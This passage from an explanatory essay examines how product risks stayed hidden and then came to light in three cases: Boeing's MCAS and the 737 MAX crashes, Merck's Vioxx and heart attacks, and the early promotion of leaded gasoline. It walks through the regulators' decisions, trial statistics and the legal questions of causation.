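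An airline that already flew the 737 NG would therefore save a great deal by choosing the MAX over the Airbus, if the FAA required no more than Level B training. The House Transportation Committee found that in December 2011 Boeing had signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the MAX's first American customer, promising at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

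Southwest had an ordinary reason to want this clause, since longer training would have cost it money. But the clause also meant Boeing would lose money if regulators concluded that a new system was complicated enough to need practice. Airlines could compare the fuel bills and training hours on which Boeing competed, but not the risks of software they had never heard of.

This goal affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed indicator, which Boeing had fitted to its larger 787, as a check on the ordinary instruments. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. That June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

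The employees who agreed to this plan included an authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf. When Boeing surveyed these representatives in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

The FAA also reviewed the MAX as an amendment to an existing certificate, which Boeing applied for in 2012, rather than as an entirely new aircraft. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of a design the FAA had first approved in 1967. The FAA exempted it from having a type of cockpit display, common on newly certified aircraft since 1982, that lists faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing had argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive.

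### A more powerful system

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot experienced a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and took more than ten seconds to respond, a delay he found "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots react within four seconds. The result appears in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The committee's staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and the rules did not require anyone to. In 2015 one authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

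The MAX also had to behave well when close to stalling at low speed, so in March 2016 the two managers in charge of the programme approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at such speeds. According to the Justice Department, the change also widened the range of speeds at which MCAS could activate, from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to about Mach 0.2–0.8. At Mach 0.2, roughly 150 miles an hour, an aircraft has usually just taken off or is about to land, so its pilots have little height in which to recover from a dive.

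Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved the change, told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

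Some of those engineers saw part of the problem. After a test flight in June 2016, an authorized representative raised concerns about false sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. This is close to what happened on both flights that crashed.

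### What Boeing told the regulators

On the day the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight crew operating manual. The FAA agreed. The committee's staff could not tell whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The pilot may not have known about the redesign, since he seems to have learned of its effects only later that year.

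In August 2016 the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally chose Level B training, on condition that Boeing made no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. The group based this decision on outdated information from June 2015, when Boeing had told it that MCAS could activate only in high-speed wind-up turns.

On November 15, 2016, the chief technical pilot was flying a simulator when he noticed MCAS operating at low speed. He messaged a colleague, "shocker alerT!" and then "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them. Boeing admitted that from then on both men knew the training group had relied on outdated facts and chose not to correct them. A week later the chief technical pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the group's draft report on the MAX, saying that the system operated outside normal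 flight. He repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published the report in July without mentioning MCAS, and the airlines' manuals and training materials also left it out.

Boeing had told another FAA office, which judged airworthiness, about the wider speed range, but the two offices had different managers and did not share what they knew. The Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded that the FAA first got a complete picture of MCAS in a review it began in January 2019, after the first crash.

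The settlement describes a fraud by two technical pilots, an account that Boeing's senior managers could accept fairly comfortably. A Texas jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, and the chat suggests that the company's engineers had not kept him informed. The committee's evidence shows a wider failure, in which people held different pieces of information and the company's sales promise gave all of them a reason not to put the pieces together. But the chief technical pilot was not a reluctant participant. In 2017 he talked an airline out of simulator training for the MAX, and he wrote to a colleague that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

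Boeing also kept quiet about a faulty alert that was supposed to warn pilots on every MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional display, and more than 80 percent of the fleet did not have it. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash. The operating manual it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

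### Lion Air flight 610

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to one of Lion Air's MAX aircraft. On the next flight, the sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot in the cockpit realized what was happening and told the crew to cut electric power to the stabilizer. They flew on safely to Jakarta. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded the warnings he had seen, but not how the crew had dealt with the stabilizer.

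The next day another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep control, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Many people could reasonably blame Lion Air for the crash. The European Union had banned the airline from its airspace from 2007 to 2016, and the airline had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots and working them hard. The mechanic offered photographs as proof of the sensor repair, but investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. Another crew had survived the same fault a day earlier by using switches that every 737 pilot should know about.

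But the earlier crew had a third pilot to help. The captain of flight 610 had flown Boeing 737s for over 5,100 hours and his first officer for over 4,200, but neither had been taught about MCAS. A bad repair may explain why a sensor failed, but not why the aircraft was designed so that one failed sensor could force it into a dive.

### Five months in service

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings on November 6, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had mentioned it in a draft of the directive and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to its customers on November 10, after airlines asked about it.

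In December the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding it.

The estimate looks less alarming when one spreads it over the years it covered, which may help to explain that decision. Suppose that the 3,600 aircraft on order in 2017 would each fly for thirty years. Fifteen crashes would then mean one for every 7,200 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 250 of them were in service at the end of October 2018, judging from the number that Boeing had delivered with the broken alert. In five months, those 250 would be expected to have

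250 × (5/12) ÷ 7,200 ≈ 0.014 crashes,

or about one chance in seventy. On these rough assumptions, the FAA could believe that it had time to wait for a repair.

The MAX had already crashed once in 17 months, while its fleet grew from nothing to about 250 aircraft. If the fleet grew steadily, that was one crash in roughly 180 aircraft-years, about forty times the estimated rate. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, and the FAA may have expected pilots to cope better after its warning. But Boeing had not told the FAA that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond.

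Meanwhile, Boeing tried to minimize pilot training. It wrote to the FAA in January 2019 that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of training were still valid. It also proposed that training on the revised system be Level A, which would require pilots only to read printed material. An internal FAA review, drafted by February 8, found no rule violations in how Boeing had certified the system. On March 1, the FAA warned Boeing that Level A might not be enough.

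Buyers and investors were not very worried either. Boeing's count of net orders for the MAX passed 5,000 in December 2018, less than two months after the crash. Its shares rose about 15 percent, from $383 three weeks before the crash to $440 by March 1, 2019, while the wider American market fell slightly. These prices show that four months after the crash the market did not expect it to cost Boeing much, though measuring how investors reacted to the crash itself would take an event study.

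### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with no known technical problems. Soon after a normal take-off, its left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

The explanations given for the Lion Air crash did not fit Ethiopian Airlines. Experienced American pilots had praised its training, and the captain had flown Boeing 737s for over 5,500 hours, although he had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13. The grounding lasted well over a year and cost Boeing many billions of dollars.

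The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), which left the dismissal of the criminal case against Boeing in place, attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. That explanation fits the first crash better than the second, because Boeing had described the system to its airline customers by March 2019 and the Ethiopian crew still lost control. Boeing's fixes also went beyond giving pilots more information. The company revised MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training.

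### Why two crashes settled the matter

Regulators grounded the MAX after it had been in service for 22 months. Lung cancer, by contrast, took decades to appear, and each case looked like any other. A false MCAS activation could kill everyone on board within minutes, and a crash that kills 189 people makes the news around the world. Governments routinely investigate such crashes, so no one first has to prove that there is something to investigate.

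Investigators also had the planes' flight recorders, which are built to survive a crash and store sensor readings, pilots' actions and the movements of the controls. With these records, they could count the MCAS activations and match each one to a false reading. Boeing could warn of false readings within eight days of the first crash. There is no comparable record of which of a smoker's cells turned cancerous and why.

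Even so, one crash had several possible explanations, and the second removed most of them. Suppose that after the Lion Air crash an expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that the airline was mainly to blame and a 20 percent chance that the aircraft was. Suppose too that the chance of a second, similar crash at another airline within five months was 5 percent if the aircraft was at fault, and 1 in 10,000 if it was not. After the second crash, the odds that the aircraft was to blame would be

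(0.20 × 0.05) : (0.80 × 0.0001), or 125 to 1.

These numbers are invented, but the expert could start out much more sceptical and still change her mind. The concealment mattered so much after the first crash because an expert who knew about the single sensor, the simulator test and the skipped failure analysis would not have started at 20 percent. Boeing had this information in October 2018, and the FAA learned only some of it over the following weeks. In December Boeing told the agency that it had not re-examined possible failures after the 2016 redesign, but the FAA did not treat this as a breach of its rules.

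### Airlines buy the aircraft and passengers bear the risk

An airline that loses an aircraft also loses staff and bookings, and it faces lawsuits. But most of those who died on the two flights were passengers, who have no say in which aircraft an airline buys. They choose a flight mainly by price, route and time, and the airline may change the aircraft after they have paid. In the terms of the chainsaw example, the airline chose the product but bore only part of the loss, and before the first crash it could see almost none of the risk.

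Boeing's 2021 settlement of roughly $2.5 billion included $1.77 billion for the airlines that had bought the MAX and $500 million for the families and heirs of the 346 people who died, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). These amounts reflect the fact that airlines had lost the use of their aircraft and had contracts with Boeing, while passengers had contracts only with the airlines.

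Once the MAX was flying again, airlines ordered about 750 in 2021, 700 in 2022 and nearly 1,000 in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). They may have been right to trust the repaired aircraft, much as shoppers trusted Tylenol in sealed packages. They also had few alternatives, since Airbus was the only other large maker of airliners of that size.

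## Vioxx: when the harm looks like a common disease

Heart attacks are common, and doctors seldom look beyond the patient's age, smoking or blood pressure for a cause, whereas air crashes are rare and governments investigate almost every one. Merck's painkiller Vioxx made heart attacks more likely among people who were mostly middle-aged or older, many of whom would have had one anyway. It went on sale in the United States in May 1999, and some 80 million people worldwide had taken it when Merck withdrew it on September 30, 2004. The first strong sign of danger had come in March 2000, in a trial that Merck paid for.

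### One doctor and a hundred patients

If a doctor has 100 patients on a new painkiller, and 1 percent of such patients would have a heart attack in any year without it, she can expect one case a year, or two if the drug doubles the risk. Chance easily hides the difference. She will see two or more heart attacks in about 26 percent of years if the drug is harmless, and one or none in about 40 percent of years if it doubles the risk. A year with exactly two heart attacks is only about one and a half times as likely with the dangerous drug as with the harmless one, so it should hardly change her mind. She also can't know how the same patients would have fared without the pill.

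Suppose that a trial gives the drug to 4,000 people and a placebo to 4,000 similar people for a year. The researchers should expect about 80 heart attacks in the first group and 40 in the second. If the drug had no effect on heart attacks, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in a thousand. Each patient's risk is the same as in the doctor's practice, but the trial has enough patients to reveal the increase.

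If an illness affects 1 percent of people a year, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling of the risk. The number needed rises steeply for rarer illnesses. In the trials of Vioxx in patients with painful joints or backs, the typical rate of heart attacks in the comparison groups was about 1.5 per 1,000 patients a year, which would require about 16,000 people in each group. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) notes that an analysis of eight early trials with 5,435 patients had found similar rates of clot-related illness with Vioxx, placebo and older painkillers. Trials of that size could easily have missed a doubling of heart attacks.

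Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* estimates that more than 90 percent of serious reactions go unreported, and says that such reports are a poor way to detect illnesses that are already common. A doctor may well report liver failure in a patient who has just started a new pill, but is much less likely to report a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis.

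### A safer painkiller

Ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two related enzymes. One, COX-2, helps produce pain and inflammation. The other, COX-1, helps protect the stomach lining and helps platelets form clots. Blocking both relieves pain but can cause ulcers and bleeding. By one estimate, these drugs put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500 each year. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocked COX-2 and largely spared COX-1.

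Merck wanted to prove that this made the drug safer for the stomach, and sponsored a trial called VIGOR. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues reported the results in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (2000). They randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, at 301 centres in 22 countries, to take either naproxen or Vioxx. The daily dose of Vioxx was 50 milligrams, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. The typical patient stayed in the trial for nine months.

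The two drugs relieved arthritis equally well, but fewer people on Vioxx had ulcers, bleeding and similar stomach problems (56, compared with 121 on naproxen). The most serious of these problems affected 16 people on Vioxx and 37 on naproxen. However, 0.4 percent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group. Bombardier and colleagues described this difference as a lower risk with naproxen, and gave the percentages without the number of heart attacks.

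The trial recorded 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, but the data submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* included only 17 of the 20. Counting all 20, 21 fewer people had a serious stomach problem on Vioxx than on naproxen, but 16 more had heart attacks.

The journal's editors learned of the three missing cases in 2001, when the FDA published fuller data, and assumed they had come to light too late for the paper. Lawyers suing Merck later obtained an internal memorandum. Based on it, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) wrote in *Expression of Concern* that at least two of the paper's authors had known of the cases four and a half months before publication. Someone had also deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. The authors replied in 2006 that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance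 for counting such events. They had not told readers in the paper that this date was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems.

The missing cases mattered most because they weakened the paper's reassurance to ordinary patients. Bombardier and colleagues reported that the excess heart attacks were concentrated in the 4 percent of patients whose history of heart trouble meant they should have been taking aspirin, and that the difference among everyone else was not statistically significant. The editors calculated that everyone else had 9 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, or 12 and 4 once the missing cases were included. With so few cases, even a threefold difference could just about be chance, but it was a poor basis for telling people with healthy hearts that they had nothing to worry about.

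### The naproxen explanation

VIGOR had no placebo group, because its designers thought it wrong to leave people with rheumatoid arthritis untreated. When patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, the trial alone could not show whether Vioxx caused them or naproxen prevented them. Aspirin prevents some heart attacks by blocking COX-1 in platelets, and naproxen blocks COX-1 too. Merck adopted the naproxen explanation in a press release of March 27, 2000, without mentioning that Vioxx itself might promote clots. Green's *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and Pharmaceutical Ethics* describes how the company's research chief, Edward Scolnick, defended the explanation to the board a month later.

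Merck had some grounds for the naproxen explanation. Its scientists had looked at early results from a trial of whether Vioxx slowed Alzheimer's disease, which compared the drug with placebo in more than 2,000 people, and had found no difference in heart problems. In VIGOR, cardiovascular deaths were equally common in the two groups. John Martin, a lawyer whom Merck later commissioned to investigate its conduct, concluded that its scientists and managers had genuinely believed the explanation. The FDA, which had the data, thought the explanation possible and left the drug on sale.

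The difficulty was that naproxen would have to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks to account for the whole gap between 20 and 4, while aspirin prevents roughly a third. Nobody had run a trial to test whether naproxen protects the heart. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, later pooled eleven studies of patient records and found that people taking naproxen had about 14 percent fewer heart attacks. With that much protection, the Vioxx group in VIGOR would have had about 1.2 times as many heart attacks as the naproxen group, but it had 5 times as many. The studies Merck funded tended to show more protection than the others.

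Merck's advertising is harder to defend than its hypothesis. Green recounts that Merck's sales force of more than 3,000 had a folding card to use with doctors. According to the card, patients on Vioxx were eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs. The figures came from short trials completed before the drug went on sale, and Merck's executives knew that these trials had limited scientific value. Green accepts that the managers may have acted in good faith, but argues that a drug company should have to show that it relied on sound data and took every reasonable step to protect patients.

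He also describes an obstacle that Merck did not create. The direct test was to give thousands of people Vioxx or a placebo and count heart attacks, but the FDA's ethical rules did not allow a trial that exposed volunteers to a suspected danger without any prospect of benefit, so the evidence would have to come from trials with another purpose.

### What patients, doctors and investors did

Merck spent $160.8 million advertising Vioxx directly to the public in 2000, the most spent on any prescription drug that year and about twice what the maker of its main rival, Celebrex, spent. Green puts sales that year at just over $1.5 billion, while Rotthoff (2007), in *Product Liability Litigation*, gives $2 billion. By 2003 worldwide sales were $2.5 billion. Concern about heart attacks had hurt sales, according to CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004), but an analyst quoted there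 said Merck expected them to reach $2.8 billion to $3 billion in 2004.

Rotthoff reports that a Vioxx pill sold for as much as $3, compared with about 6 cents for naproxen, and that for most people the two relieved pain equally well. Buyers were paying up to fifty times as much for a lower risk of stomach bleeding. Many of them had insurance that covered most of the price, and their doctors chose the drug. Kirchner summarized VIGOR for family doctors in *Tips from Other Journals* and ended by asking whether fewer bleeds would save enough money to justify the cost of the new pills.

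Public warnings about Vioxx grew stronger in 2001. In August the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a study that raised a "cautionary flag" about Vioxx and the heart. On September 17 the FDA wrote to Merck that the company's promotional campaign "misrepresents the safety profile for Vioxx", as quoted in CBS News' *Why Merck Will Win Its Vioxx Supreme Court Case*. The agency posted the letter on its website three days later.

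Merck's shares fell 6.6 percent by September 25 and were slightly above their earlier price by October 1, according to Taft's *Top 20 Food and Drug Cases, 2009 & Cases to Watch, 2010* (2023). These figures are a rough guide at best, because they are not adjusted for the volatile market in the first two weeks of trading after the September 11 attacks. But investors did not treat the letter as lasting bad news, whereas the shares lost more than a quarter of their value in a day when Merck withdrew Vioxx three years later.

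The dip later became evidence in a lawsuit, *Merck v. Reynolds*. Shareholders sued in November 2003, claiming that Merck had misled them about the drug's risks. Dorsey's *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010) explains that the law gave them two years from the discovery of the facts that made up the fraud. Merck argued that the FDA's letter had revealed those facts in September 2001, so the lawsuit was about two months late. In effect, Merck was arguing that investors should have seen through its reassurances. An appeals court ruled against Merck, partly because the company had kept offering those reassurances after the letter, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in April 2010.

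In April 2002 the FDA and Merck added a warning about heart attacks and strokes to Vioxx's label, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* Sales held up, and the drug stayed on the market for another two and a half years.

### The trial that ended sales

A trial called APPROVe settled the question. Merck sponsored it to find out whether Vioxx prevented polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Because the trial tested a possible new benefit, the researchers could compare the drug with a placebo. At 108 centres in 29 countries, they enrolled 2,586 people who had already had a polyp removed, and assigned half of them to take 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day for three years. Committees of doctors who did not know which patients were taking the drug checked each reported heart attack, stroke or other clot.

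Bresalier and colleagues counted 46 patients with such events in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group. Adjusted for time in the trial, the rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients a year, a relative risk of 1.92. The 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) was wide, from 1.19 to 3.11. The difference came mainly from strokes and heart attacks, with 21 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 9 in the placebo group. Ten people died in each group.

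The outside safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. Raymond Gilmartin, the chief executive, said that the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label but that patients had other treatments available. Some of the lawyers who sued Merck doubted his explanation, but the company acted voluntarily and gave up its third-largest product.

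Merck emphasized that the extra risk had appeared only after 18 months of use, which would have meant that taking the drug briefly did not raise the risk. In the first 18 months, 22 people on Vioxx and 20 on placebo had clot-related events. After that, 24 people on Vioxx and 6 on placebo did. But the researchers had not planned to divide the data at that point. The rate in the Vioxx group rose modestly, from 1.33 to 1.71 events per 100 patients a year, while the placebo group's rate fell by two thirds, from 1.13 to 0.38. People usually have more heart trouble as they age, so part of the late gap may have arisen because the placebo group had unusually few events by chance. Jüni and colleagues found about the same increase in risk in trials shorter than six months as in longer ones, though the finding rested on few cases.

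The finding held up when researchers followed most of the patients for at least a year after they stopped taking the pills. By then, 76 people in the Vioxx group and 46 in the placebo group had had clots, according to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*.

### How early could anyone have known?

Jüni and colleagues added up the Vioxx trials in the order they finished to find when the danger would have become clear. By the end of 2000, the trials in patients with arthritis and similar conditions had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 people. Patients on Vioxx had 2.30 times the heart attack risk of those in the comparison groups, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in a hundred. The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

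Merck's own pooled analysis, published in 2001, covered more than 28,000 patients and found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. The two results are less contradictory than they look. Merck's researchers combined heart attacks with strokes and other deaths, which would dilute an effect mostly on heart attacks. The result of Jüni and colleagues depended heavily on VIGOR, which supplied more than a third of the heart attacks. Their relative risk against placebo alone was 1.04, which seems consistent with Merck's finding but rested on so few cases that the true value could have been anywhere from about a third to three.

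In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen question by using only Merck's placebo-controlled trials, 30 of them, with about 20,000 people. By December 2000, when 21 of the trials had finished, people taking Vioxx had 2.18 times the placebo group's rate of deaths and clot-related events, as HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports. Six months later the estimate had dropped to 1.35 times, and by September 2004 it was 1.43 times. An analyst who pooled the trials at the end of 2000 would have been right to worry but would have overestimated the danger. Ross was not a neutral observer. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 08-905* lists him among the outside experts who filed a brief in the shareholders' case. But the data were Merck's, and no one was better placed than Merck to do this analysis in 2000.

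The number of people the drug harmed is much less certain. In November 2004 David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug-safety office, told a Senate committee that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He had applied the relative risks from VIGOR and APPROVe to the number of people who took the drug. His earlier estimate, based on the records of a large California health insurer, was about 28,000.

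A simple calculation shows why the range is so wide. American pharmacies filled about 107 million prescriptions for Vioxx, which makes about 9 million patient-years of use if each lasted a month. APPROVe found 0.72 extra events per 100 patient-years, which would mean about 64,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and other clots. The confidence interval around that 0.72 runs from 0.19 to 1.25, so the total could be anything from 17,000 to 111,000. The uncertainty is greater still because some Vioxx patients were sicker than those in the trial and some took higher doses.

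Some published estimates are cruder. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* suggests there may have been 1.3 million extra events worldwide, by multiplying APPROVe's excess of 16 per 1,000 patients by the 80 million people who took the drug. That assumes everyone took it for as long as the trial's patients, who averaged more than two years, but many people must have taken it for only a few weeks.

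Hospital figures are also some evidence of an effect. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that hospital stays for heart attacks rose 18.5 percent while Vioxx was on sale, and that they closely tracked prescriptions for Vioxx and Celebrex. But in 2000 cardiologists also adopted a broader definition of a heart attack, based on a more sensitive blood test, which would have increased diagnoses anyway.

### Did the drug cause this heart attack?

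A court has to decide about one patient. Suppose that 100 people in some group would have had a heart attack or stroke without Vioxx and that 192 have one with it. The drug accounts for 92 of the 192 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular one, if nothing else distinguishes them, is 92/192, or 48 percent. If RR is the relative risk, the probability of causation is

(RR − 1) / RR.

In an American civil case, the injured person must usually show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, meaning a probability above 50 percent. The formula passes 50 percent when the relative risk passes 2, and many courts have used that figure as a benchmark for evidence from studies of groups. APPROVe's relative risk of 1.92 falls just short. The result depends, however, on which of the trial's figures one uses:

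| Events counted in APPROVe | Relative risk | Probability that Vioxx caused the event |
|---|---|---|
| All clot-related events, whole trial | 1.92 | 48% |
| Heart attacks and other cardiac events | 2.80 | 64% |
| All clot-related events, first 18 months | 1.18 | 15% |
| All clot-related events, after 18 months | 4.45 | 78% |

A lawyer for a patient who had a heart attack after two years on Vioxx would cite the second or fourth row. Merck's lawyers would cite the third against anyone who had taken the drug for a month. In 2011 the Texas Supreme Court threw out a jury's award to the family of a man who had taken Vioxx for less than a month, because the family could not cite studies showing a doubled risk in people who had used it as he had.

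Smoking easily passes this test. At the relative risk of 10.8 in the Surgeon General's 1964 report, the chance that smoking caused a smoker's lung cancer is about 91 percent. Smokers lost in court for other reasons. Mesothelioma has very few causes other than asbestos, so the chance that asbestos caused a given case is close to 100 percent.

The formula gives only an average, and a patient with a weak heart may face a larger or smaller increase in risk than a healthy one. It can also understate the drug's role. If Vioxx brought forward a heart attack that would otherwise have come three years later, a trial long enough to cover both dates would count no extra heart attack, although the patient lost three years of health because of the drug.

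In almost every case, Merck could say that the patient was old, overweight or a smoker and might have had a heart attack without the drug, and it was often right. The all-or-nothing test makes this defence very valuable to a maker. If courts applied a relative risk of 1.92 to every case, Merck would pay for none of the injuries, even though its drug had caused 48 in every 100. At a relative risk of 2.1, it would pay for all of them, including the 48 in every 100 that the drug had not caused. At 1.92, a court could instead award each patient 48 percent of the loss, which would charge the maker for roughly the harm it did, but American courts have seldom awarded damages that way.

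## Leaded gasoline: when the harm falls on people who did not buy

Patients who took Vioxx risked heart attacks themselves, so they had a reason to learn whether it was dangerous. Drivers who bought leaded gasoline had almost no such reason, because each car's exhaust spread the lead to everyone nearby. Lead damages the brain and nerves, especially in young children. The fuel went on sale in the United States in February 1923, and by the early 1970s American cars were burning at least 200,000 tons of lead a year.

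### What lead did for an engine

In a gasoline engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. Higher compression gets more power from each gallon, but if it is too high, some of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it. This makes a knocking noise, reduces power and may damage the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's research team at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon stopped the knock. Drivers got quicker acceleration and more power on hills, and carmakers could build engines with higher compression.

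*Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) shows that GM's researchers knew alcohol and benzene also prevented knock, and that oil companies were already selling benzene blends. But a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon, and its makers held the patents on it. In 1923 Midgley calculated that a profit of 3 cents a gallon on a fifth of the market would bring in $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive, with the chemical company DuPont as a partner. They called the fuel "Ethyl" and left "lead" off the label.

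Midgley said publicly that lead was the only material available. That was false, although replacing it would have been a large undertaking. His profit estimate implies that Americans burned about 6 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so a blend with 10 percent alcohol would have needed about 600 million gallons of alcohol a year.

### The deaths of 1924

Tetraethyl lead is far more dangerous pure than diluted in gasoline. In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and became violent. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), report that 5 of the 49 workers died and 35 others had severe symptoms. Workers had already died at GM's and DuPont's plants. Counts of the deaths at the three companies' plants range from 13 to 19.

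Midgley told reporters that workers had ignored instructions, and he washed his hands in the fluid to show that brief contact was harmless. About a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel.

Within days of the first death, the federal Bureau of Mines published reassuring results from tests that exposed animals to exhaust. GM had paid for the tests, and the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve anything the bureau published. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up.

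In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General held a conference on the fuel. Frank Howard of Ethyl called lead an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed.

The conference led to a study of 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. It compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded fuel with others who did not, and with men from two dusty lead works. The expert committee in charge reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease, and it asked Congress to pay for more research. The men who used the fuel had done so for about two years at most, and the study included no children.

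A member of the committee estimated that traffic would put about 0.02 micrograms of lead in each cubic metre of air. He relied on an Ethyl test suggesting that most of the lead stayed in the engine. By the 1960s city air commonly contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, more than fifty times his estimate, partly because there were many more cars.

Sales resumed in 1926, and from 1930 until the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead. The Bayway disaster had changed how companies made the additive, but not how much they sold. Ethyl's new safety measures for its workers removed the only part of the harm that anyone could easily see.

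### Research from a single laboratory

Government research lapsed, and the work of Robert Kehoe, a young physician whom GM had hired in 1924 to investigate the poisonings, took its place. He became Ethyl's medical director and also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, reports that the lead industry built the laboratory, financed most of its research and paid Kehoe's salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. For about four decades, almost everything American officials knew about lead and health came from him.

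Kehoe held that lead was a natural part of the human body, that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that lead did no harm below a threshold. In some of his experiments, volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, the level at which a doctor would start to notice symptoms. His approach was reasonable for detecting acute poisoning in grown men, but it could not detect subtler damage or show what lead did to small children.

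Kehoe's evidence that lead was natural in the human body was weaker. Needleman (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that his first comparison group worked in the same Dayton plant as the men who handled the additive. When critics objected, Kehoe tested villagers in Mexico, found lead in them too, and took this as confirmation. But the villagers ate from dishes that contained lead.

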